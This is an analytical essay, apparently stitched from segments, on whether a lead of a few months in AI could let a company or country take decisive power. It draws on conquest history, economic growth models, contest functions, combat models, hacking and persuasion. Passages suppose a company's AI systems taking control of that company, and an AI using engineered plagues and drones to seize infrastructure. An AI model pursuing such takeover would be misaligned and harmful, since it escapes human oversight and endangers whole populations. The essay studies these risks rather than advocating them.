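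Kokotajlo mainly replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that AI made more effective, along with some "skullduggery", rather than going to war with the United States. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of the company. Small groups have often gained control of large ones from within, so comparing a company's output with the world's does not settle whether the company could do the same.

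### The Spanish conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo uses three sixteenth-century campaigns as evidence that a small group can defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he controlled the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

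These men had better technology, but their opponents could still kill them, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico gave up their metal armour for local cloth armour. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar societies, from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast. Both Cortés and Pizarro took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time.

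Cortés also had a great deal of local help, with somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors joining his roughly 1,000 Spaniards for the final attack on the Aztec capital. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. A leader with slightly better AI might likewise start with a small faction and add to it, without having to be stronger than everyone else at the start.

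Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success, since smallpox spread through Mexico during the war and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then took this back after reading three history books. Neither disease nor disruption helped Albuquerque. Another objection was that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and wanted allies against the strongest local power. The Spaniards also left most local rulers in place for years and used existing systems of tribute and forced labour. On this account, they took over one side of a local war, and their control was much looser at first than "conquest" implies.

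The conquests are strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need more resources than everyone else combined, but weaker evidence about a lead of a few months. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or gunpowder, so they were much further behind their attackers than any rival is behind today's leading AI companies. Albuquerque faced more equal opponents, some of whom had more cannons than he did, but he took ports without overthrowing the empires behind them. An established rival with similar AI would also look for allies, and could offer them much the same help.

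### An advantage in one capability

A single crucial capability could be enough for a decisive advantage, even without a lead in general technology. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) argues that even a small edge in such a capability may be enough if attack is easier than defence. In his example, an AI develops plagues faster than people can develop vaccines, then uses drone factories it has legally bought to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities.

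Sotala's argument that attackers have the advantage draws partly on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers adopt new technology sooner than institutions do and that a defender has to succeed every time. But Schneier also says that society mostly wins, because attackers rarely do enough damage to destroy it. A small lead would therefore be decisive only in a field where one successful attack does lasting harm.

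Advances in AI could produce such an edge even if overall progress is smooth. A reader of Kokotajlo's retraction expected each new capability to improve quickly at first, while the easy discoveries last, and then level off. Different developers would lead in different fields at any given time. Kokotajlo thought these differences might average out if a takeover requires many capabilities. But if one capability is enough, as in Sotala's example, a company only slightly ahead overall could have a large temporary lead in the field that matters.

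Sotala adds a harder requirement, that whoever destroys an economy must be able to replace what they depended on, such as power stations. An AI with no biological parts might use a plague freely, but people who want to rule a country could catch the disease and would lose the workers, soldiers and taxpayers they hoped to control. They need weapons that harm only their opponents. Hacking and targeted drone strikes fit this need better, but a rival only months behind will soon have similar tools.

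## Whether a small lead grows or leaks away

A developer can extend its lead by spending its higher income on chips, learning from having more users, and using its best AI to develop the next model. Rivals narrow the lead by copying the developer's models, stealing its secrets and hiring its staff. Sytsma's model, which RAND published in February 2026, includes both sets of forces for two rival economies. In the model, whether a lead grows depends on the strength of these forces and hardly at all on the size of the lead.

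### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma imagines a leading and a following bloc of countries in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can replace human labour in any task. The blocs differ in the quality of their AI (the technology gap), how widely their economies use it (the deployment gap), and their supply of chips, data centres and energy (the hardware gap). Sytsma measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, where 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor of about two and 1.4 by a factor of about four.

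The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months. Once this has faded, and while both blocs have enough hardware, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap
- change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λ values describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, for instance because the follower copies the leader's technology. With a λx of −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means the leader's better AI helps it improve AI even faster, so the gap widens. The other three values link the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, ρ how much use increases when AI improves, and μ how strongly a higher income raises investment in hardware.

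These links can widen the gaps even if each gap would close by itself. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, λx and λz are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The technology gap grows when the deployment gap is more than 0.22 times as large (0.2 ÷ 0.9), because learning from use then outweighs copying. The deployment gap grows when it is less than 4.5 times as large as the technology gap (0.9 ÷ 0.2), so both gaps grow between these limits. For other values, such a range exists only if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. In the flywheel example, the products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows without any self-improving AI.

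This condition applies as long as the leader has enough hardware to run all the AI it wants. If hardware runs short, the hardware gap determines how much AI the leader can use, and therefore how much it learns. The leader can then widen its lead only by investing its extra income in more hardware, and the gaps grow if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ).

In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the products are 0.08 and 0.0225, so the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, they are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead shrinks. The table applies both conditions to all four of Sytsma's examples.

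| Example | Plenty of hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (progress slows and spreads quickly) | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Shrinks once hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Grows |
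| Intelligence explosion (λx of 0.1) | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Grows |

Solving the equations for the flywheel example shows that the gaps double about every year when hardware is plentiful, but only every four and a half years when it is scarce. The stable gap closes when hardware is scarce, but it takes about 30 years to halve, so a follower in that position would stay behind for a generation.

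Kokotajlo asked how many years ahead a leader must be, but Sytsma's model has no such threshold. Even a tiny lead grows if the forces that widen gaps are stronger than those that narrow them, and even a two-year lead fades if they are weaker. The leader in models need not lead in deployment. Sytsma suggests that China could gain an advantage without the best models because it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale.

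### What the simulations depend on

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 random combinations from wide ranges and simulated each for 20 years. The gap tended to close in about 20% of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. About 96% of these extreme outcomes involved self-reinforcing AI progress (λx above zero). A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the gap closed.

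The choice of ranges explains much of this result. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcement from the start. Under his conditions, none of those runs can converge. His published totals therefore allow a rough estimate of how the runs with and without self-reinforcement ended.

| Outcome after 20 years | Runs with self-reinforcing AI progress (about 2,500) | Runs without it (about 1,500) |
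|---|---|---|
| Gap tends to close | None | 56% |
| Gap tends to grow but stays below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Gap reaches 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

Someone who thinks self-reinforcement has a 10% chance should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases, compared with about half in Sytsma's sample. The simulations are better evidence about which assumptions lead to dominance than about how likely dominance is.

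The upper limit of 0.50 comes from an estimate of what automated research could do. AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma supposes that automation makes this four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds 3 × 1.4 a year to the leader's rate. He counts half of the improvement as relevant and assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. This seems to estimate how much faster the leader improves than the follower. But in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so the model matches this estimate only when the leader's AI is already almost three times as good as the follower's.

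The result also depends on the follower going without automated research for a long time. In the runs with self-reinforcement, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap, though Sytsma says that some took only three. The median for the other extreme runs was about 14.5 years. Today's followers are months behind, so they would probably automate their own research long before then. The capability gap could still widen, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, but the follower would keep reaching the leader's earlier position a few months later.

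Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader once the income gap reached fivefold. His strongest policy, which restricts the leader's chips, slows its research and limits its investment, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcement, although there were only about 80 such runs. With self-reinforcement, it succeeded in about 12% of runs, or about 25% when the follower acted earlier. A weaker policy of keeping the leader out of foreign markets almost never worked against self-reinforcement.

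The policies fail partly because even the strongest version is assumed to lower λx by only 0.06, while λx is as high as 0.50 in the self-reinforcing runs. Sharing or stealing the leader's research could lower λx by far more. Sytsma's finding is therefore evidence against relying on late export controls and investment restrictions, but it is less informative about other responses.

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey. His model has no alliances or third countries, and it assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. He also keeps every value constant for 20 years, although he notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at some large size. Even so, a 100-fold income gap would matter a great deal, because a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten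 times the follower's entire annual output.

### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress

Self-reinforcement determines the outcome of most of these runs, so it matters whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that these systems cannot yet design and develop their successors on their own.

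*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the AI companies' own measurements. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the company's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

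Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. These figures show that researchers use AI much more than they did, but they don't show how much faster the research goes, because discoveries may not increase in proportion to the amount of code written.

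Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

1. **The return to research**, which is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. The researchers estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
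2. **The response of research to better AI**, which is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **The response of AI to better algorithms**, which they estimate at about 6.5 on the same index.

The unknown second quantity must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research per index point. The estimate of its present value starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. For the product to reach 1, engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

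The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If productivity doubled, the figure would be about 4% per point. The threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and AI might already have crossed it. Two of these researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation was very loose and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

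If AI makes its own progress faster and faster, the factor by which the leader's AI is better than the follower's keeps growing, even if both follow the same path a few months apart. If progress slows without extra researchers or chips, that factor shrinks. A product of 0.6 therefore implies that Sytsma's λx is negative today, even before any leaks. But Sytsma describes a later period with much better AI, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

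They also give reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. AI may improve some parts of the work much more than others. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, cutting one step's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Many better algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so a developer that did not add chips would eventually stop gaining from them. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slowly at messier work such as running an organisation.

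Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that AI models become central to their own development, but that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. The more agents a company adds, the more they repeat one another's work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and that this feedback can start before progress visibly speeds up. The pace of new releases is therefore a poor indicator of whether the feedback has started.

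If an acceleration did begin, Cunningham and colleagues think developers with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up far apart in capabilities and power. This is a judgement rather than a result of their equations, which do not model competition between developers.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the country that leads in AI might grow so much faster than the others that it gained a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. His scenarios involve trade, the spread of technology and resources in space, and in them one nation might control more than 99% of world output. Sytsma's 100-fold income gap would give the leader about the same share if the two blocs had equal populations and no other countries existed.

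The argument that a small lead grows depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If two economies double every ten years, the larger one keeps the same share of total output. But AGI could let an economy produce additional workers as easily as machines, and each increase in output could make the next one faster. An economy that started earlier would then pull further ahead.

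Suppose the leader and the rest of the world start with equal output and grow along the same path, with the rest of the world a fixed time behind. To produce 99% of total output, the leader must produce 99 times as much as the rest, so its output must double between six and seven more times than theirs.

| Lead over the rest of the world | Doubling time needed for 99% of world output |
|---|---|
| 4 months | About 18 days |
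| 9 months | About 6 weeks |
| 3 years | About 5 and a half months |

With a lead of the size common in 2026, the leader's whole economy, including its factories, mines and power stations, would have to double in a few weeks. Software can improve that fast, but it is much harder to imagine buildings and machines multiplying at that speed. A lead of several years would require slower growth, but still far faster than any economy has achieved. A country that began with less than half of world output would need to grow even faster.

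Trade could widen or narrow the lead. The leader could earn enormous sums by selling AI services, but its customers would also use those services to grow. It might also need foreign minerals and components, so other countries could slow it down with an embargo. Forethought's post sets aside whether they would intervene militarily, and Davidson says he holds his conclusions lightly. A leader could therefore outgrow its rivals economically if its lead were long and well protected, but this gives little support to the idea that a lead of a few months is enough.

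### How a lead leaks away

Sytsma's λx includes every way the follower can catch up in technology. At his most negative value, −0.30, the gap halves in a little over two years. He based his range of values mainly on studies finding that ordinary research loses about 15% of its value a year.

AI may spread much faster than that. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that governments gain little by giving up safety rules for leads that disappear this quickly. At that rate the gap halved every six months (a λx of about −1.4). That would be fast enough to close the gap in Sytsma's flywheel example when hardware is scarce, where the follower has to halve it every nine months. With plenty of hardware, the follower would have to halve it every two months.

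Abiri's figures probably exaggerate the effect. A gap that halved every six months would have almost disappeared by late 2026, but Chinese developers remain six to nine months behind. This steady lag means that copying and their own research keep them close but have not overcome the American advantage in chips and talent.

The follower can learn from the leader in several ways, and these have different effects on the gaps.

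**Distillation** means training a model on the answers of a better one. The follower needs only an account with the leader's service and enough money or false identities to ask many questions. The leader can look for suspicious accounts, but a determined customer can spread questions over many accounts. The leader can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it internal, but it then loses income and the chance to learn from users. Even a successful copy does not show the follower how to build the next generation.

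**Theft of model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives the follower the leader's whole system, including unreleased models, but no chips or customers. In Sytsma's flywheel example with plenty of hardware, suppose the technology and deployment gaps are equal and a single theft closes the technology gap. The deployment gap remains, so the leader keeps learning more from use, and after about a year both gaps are roughly as large as before. If hardware is scarce and all three gaps start out equal, the technology gap returns to its old size after about 16 months, and in the long run the theft sets the leader back by about a year and a half. The follower would have to steal repeatedly to stop a lead that was growing by itself.

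Sytsma makes a similar point about DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that appeared to match the best American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Its developer closed much of the capability gap through greater efficiency, but not the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

**Staff movement and open publication** spread methods as well as finished models. An engineer who changes employers can help build the next model, and may know which experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't repeat them. Published papers and open weights help everyone, including the leader. Most leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so American developers can study their work for free, but Chinese developers cannot study closed American models in the same way.

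Better security could slow some of these leaks. A company can limit which employees see important code, keep its model weights on isolated machines and stop publishing its methods. But researchers work more slowly when they can't share results freely. These measures would also do little against distillation as long as the company sells access to its best models.

Small changes in security matter most when a lead is close to the border between growing and shrinking. In Sytsma's stable-gap example with scarce hardware, the lead shrinks because λx is −0.15. If the leader reduced leaks enough to raise λx above −0.10, the lead would grow. In the flywheel example, the lead grows whether or not security improves, and in the scaling-wall example, it would shrink even if the leader cut its leaks by more than 90%.

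Automated research could make security easier. Some people expect leaks to become rare once AI systems do the work, because few humans would know the secrets and rivals could not hire or bribe the systems that did. A leader with better AI might also defend its computers better. However, a stolen copy of the model would be worth much more than it is today, because it could do the work of the leader's whole research staff. A thief with enough chips to run it could continue the research from the same point.

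## How a small edge turns into victory in a contest

A lead that never grows could still be enough to win some kinds of contest. Someone who buys 20% more lottery tickets than a rival has only a slightly better chance of winning, but someone who bids 20% more than a rival in an auction always beats them. Struggles for power fall somewhere between the two, and a small edge in AI matters much more in those that resemble an auction.

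### Hirshleifer's contest function

Economists use contest success functions to calculate each side's chance of winning from the strength it commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took a function that his fellow economist Gordon Tullock had introduced and applied it to wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. If the leader commits strength *x* and its rival commits *y*, the leader's chance of winning is:

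*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The decisiveness parameter *m* sets how steeply a strength advantage raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 1 the contest works like a lottery, and as *m* approaches infinity it becomes an auction. The result can also represent each side's share of a prize.

| Leader's strength compared with the rival's | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
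| 5% more | 51% | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| 20% more | 52% | 55% | 63% | 86% |
| Twice as much | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 16 times as much | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To win nine times out of ten, the leader must be nine times as strong as its rival when *m* = 1, about twice as strong when *m* = 3, and about 25% stronger when *m* = 10.

The size of an edge in AI is hard to measure. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 3% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it can handle tasks estimated to be about twice as long. At *m* = 10, a 3% edge gives the leader a 57% chance of winning, and a twofold edge makes winning almost certain. Neither figure measures strength in a contest, so knowing *m* would not be enough to predict who wins.

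Only the ratio of the two strengths matters in this formula. Hirshleifer also proposed a form in which the difference matters:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Here *k* plays the role of *m*. The chess ratings that Kokotajlo used to compare countries follow the same curve. With *k* = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted, a side with 12 units against 10 wins 52% of the time. With 120 against 100 it wins 69% of the time, and with 1,200 against 1,000 it wins more than 99.9%. If AI lets both sides commit far more than before, the same 20% edge could become decisive, provided *k* does not fall as the contest grows. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information. He preferred the difference form for conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or lose focus.

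In the difference form, a side that commits nothing still keeps part of the prize, because even an unopposed victor has to find and collect the spoils. Surrender can therefore be a reasonable choice. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two equally effective sides compete for a prize that one values at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units and takes 93% of the prize. The second commits none, because fighting would use up more than it could gain. Stronger motivation can have the same effect as better weapons. A court or rival company with little to gain from resisting might give up before the contest starts.

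Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals can coexist with no authority above them, each dividing its resources between producing things and fighting over them. He found that coexistence lasts only if *m* is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise the rivals may end up under a hierarchy or without any stable order. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at some value of *m* above one.

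Hausken reached the opposite result by treating each rival as a group with a collective action problem, in which each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Rivals can then coexist even when *m* is large, although the balance becomes easier to upset and fewer groups survive as *m* rises. AI could remove this collective action problem, because obedient AI systems would not hang back from a fight. Rivals that relied on them might then behave more like the single-minded actors in Hirshleifer's model.

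### Lanchester's square law

Military planners have an older and harsher model. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate. If forces *A* and *B* have effectiveness *a* and *b* per unit, their sizes change as follows:

- change in *B* = −*a* × *A*
- change in *A* = −*b* × *B*

As both forces shrink, *a* × *A*² − *b* × *B*² stays the same because the two sides' losses cancel out. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared size therefore always wins. If both forces start at size 1, *b* is 1, and *A* is 20% more effective, the quantity starts at 0.2. When *B* has nothing left, 1.2 × *A*² equals 0.2, so *A* has about 41% of its force left. With a 5% edge, the winner would have about 22% left.

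Numbers count for more than quality because fighting strength rises with the square of a force's size but only in proportion to its effectiveness. A force half the size of its enemy must be four times as effective to fight to a draw, and a force a sixteenth of the size must be 256 times as effective. A country that could build many more autonomous weapons than its rival would therefore be hard to beat with slightly better ones.

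Under the square law, an attacker also gains by fighting its opponents one at a time. Suppose a leader has 10 units and two rivals have 7 each, all equally effective. If the rivals fight together, their 14 units destroy the leader and almost 10 survive. If the leader fights them separately, it beats the first with about 7.1 units left, then narrowly beats the second. Rivals with similar systems may therefore be safe only if they act together quickly.

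The advantage shrinks if only a few units can fight at once, as in a narrow street. Losses then depend on effectiveness, not on how many units wait behind the front. If the forces are equal in size, a side that is 20% more effective wins with 17% of its force left. A force half the size of its opponent needs only twice the effectiveness to draw.

Most of Lanchester's assumptions don't hold in real wars. In his model, every unit can see and hit every enemy, and switches to a new target as soon as the old one falls. Neither side receives reinforcements, runs out of ammunition, takes cover or retreats, and chance plays no part. Hirshleifer notes that these assumptions amount to setting *m* to infinity. He also cites Trevor Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which success rose most steeply near equal strength but did not jump straight from defeat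 to victory. Dupuy's results suggest that a small edge matters most when two armies are nearly equal, though less than Lanchester's equations imply.

A lead in general-purpose AI may also not improve an army's weapons much. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. It argues that specialised data and efficient algorithms can produce military effects without the most advanced models. If so, a rival could match the leader's drones even if its AI models were months behind on every general test. The leader's model could still help to design better weapons or plan operations, but those benefits take time to reach the front.

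### How investment shifts the balance between attack and defence

The value of an edge also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. The question is relevant to AI because AI could multiply the number of weapons and software flaws available to everyone.

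Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model describes a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but there is a limit to how many troops can usefully fight at each. It must also outnumber the defender at each point it attacks, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. In their example, the border has ten points and the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one. The table applies their formula to equal armies, whose size is measured in units of the largest force that can fight at a single point.

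| Size of each army | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | None |

As both sides invest more, the added investment first helps the attacker, which can exploit gaps in a thin defense, and later helps the defender, which can fill them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their example is the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944, when a long deception campaign made the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites. They suggest that Germany could have defended each site more comfortably with much larger forces on both sides.

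In this model, a larger attacking army gains nothing once the defender has five units, because the attacker cannot bring more than one unit to any point. An edge in quality still helps, since attackers who are 20% more effective need a local advantage of only 1.67 to one. Two armies of five units would then produce a breakthrough of about 0.8 units, but with six units each the line would hold again. Heavy investment in defence can therefore offset a small edge in quality or an edge in numbers of any size.

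This pattern may not hold for every weapon. In a model of missile attacks on a ship, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 80% and the attacker fires ten missiles against ten interceptors, two get through on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get through, and a ship may not survive even a few. Defenders cannot just keep adding interceptors, because these would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might stop the attacks that would otherwise get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

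Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance between offence and defence much. His evidence includes a long-run graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, argues that such deaths do not measure the balance. This seems right, since a state that can easily conquer its neighbour may kill few people, and states may avoid the wars that have become most dangerous.

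### Hacking and code-breaking

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model concerns zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers and users. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some at random. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found and repaired. Their formula gives the number of flaws that the leader and the follower could each use against the other if both relied on the same program and the leader found about 20% more.

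| Flaws found by the leader and the follower | Flaws the leader can use | Flaws the follower can use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 60 and 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 96 and 80 | 19 | 3 |
| 100 and 83 | 17 | None |

When both sides have found few flaws, the 20% edge barely matters, and each can break into the other's systems. As they approach the last flaws, the same edge becomes a six-to-one advantage, and eventually the leader is completely safe while the follower is still exposed. A modest lead could be decisive at that point.

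Real software is unlikely to reach that point soon. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws and that repairs take effect at once. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, finding the flaws first did not protect users who were still waiting for the repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides find flaws independently. If AI tools tended to find the same flaws, defenders would do better because attackers would have fewer left to use.

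A small gain in reliability can turn a cyberattack that usually fails into one that usually works, because an intruder rarely gets all the way into a network through a single flaw. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, for example, has 32 steps. If one failure ends the attack, a model that completes each step 95% of the time completes all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time.

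AISI's 2026 network tests fit this pattern. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made a jump in hacking ability and was far ahead of all other models for a few weeks, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it. The simulated networks were unguarded, so the advantage may have been smaller against real targets.

Repeated attempts also narrow the gap. The weaker model in the example has a 19% chance of success in one attempt, but an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a guarded network, however, the first failure might raise the alarm and end the contest. The stronger model's edge therefore matters most against alert defenders, who allow few attempts, although they may also lower that model's chance of success at each step.

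Developers can use a lead for defence by giving a new model first to the companies that maintain important software. If these companies find and repair 80 of 100 flaws before attackers get a similar model, only one in five of the attackers' discoveries will still work. If both sides start on the same day, nearly all the attackers' first discoveries will work. The benefit of early access also depends on how fast people install the repairs. A few weeks may be enough to find many flaws but too short to update every hospital, factory and ministry. Defenders have longer against users of open-weight models, which have recently trailed by four to seven months on hacking.

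Early access does little to prevent a power grab from inside the developer. The plotters would have the strongest model during the weeks of early access and could decide which institutions received it.

A search for one breakthrough differs from a chain of steps because only one attempt has to succeed. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet consider problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding an algorithm that breaks a code. They estimate that a team of experts might spend a million dollars on one promising long shot, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. With that many attempts, each idea can be far worse than an expert's.

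If each attempt has the same small chance of success, a race of this kind behaves like a contest with *m* = 1. A side that makes 20% more attempts per day finds the answer first 55% of the time, and a side that makes 16 times as many finds it first 94% of the time. A small edge in model quality would therefore matter much less than a large advantage in computing power. Finding the answer first may still bring little benefit if the rival finds the same method a week later, or notices that its codes are broken and replaces them.

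### Persuasion

The best recent evidence on persuasion compares AI with people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating is a stronger sign of persuasion than agreeing with a statement in a survey because people have to give something up.

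If being three times as effective meant being three times as strong in a contest with *m* = 1, a campaign using AI would win over three out of four people against one that used only human canvassers. The study did not test such a contest or set AI against AI. On the same assumption, a rival campaign with a model 20% less persuasive would lose only 56 to 44, so the results apply most directly when one faction can use persuasive AI and its opponents cannot.

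Persuading people to change some opinions is also harder than persuading them to give to charity. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions only about 15% of the time, though this was much more often than people managed. Further messages may also have less effect on someone who has already heard both sides, which would keep *m* low.

An election can magnify a small advantage even if persuading each voter is a matter of luck. Suppose 101 undecided voters will settle the result, and one campaign has a 55% chance of winning over each of them. If they decide independently, that campaign wins a majority of them about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is more than 99%. Majority rule has turned a contest with *m* = 1 into one with a very high *m*. But real voters hear the same news and talk to one another, so one scandal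 can move thousands of them together and wipe out the advantage. The advantage also matters only when committed voters are almost evenly split.

### Which contests reward a small edge

*The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) applies the decisiveness parameter *m* to politics, strikes, lawsuits and crime as well as war. Nobody has a reliable value of *m* for a contest between two AI systems, so any ranking rests on simple models and on tests without a real opponent.

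Decisiveness is probably high where opponents meet in the open at about equal strength, where an attack succeeds only if a long series of steps all go right, or where a narrow majority wins everything. It would probably also be high in a nuclear first strike, which would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's weapons at once. Decisiveness is probably low in searching for discoveries that both sides can make, in persuading individuals who hear from both sides, and in attacking a defender that can cover every weak point. In hacking, it is probably high when defenders react quickly and low when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

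A military edge becomes less decisive when the weaker side stops fighting in the open and instead disperses, hides or draws out the conflict, as the opponents of the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A leader hoping to exploit a modest edge would therefore try to win quickly, before its rivals can disperse or join forces. Surprise helps, and a few months' lead in AI might make it easier to achieve, but rivals could use their own similar systems to watch for preparations for an attack.

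## Whether a lead could overpower other states and their nuclear weapons

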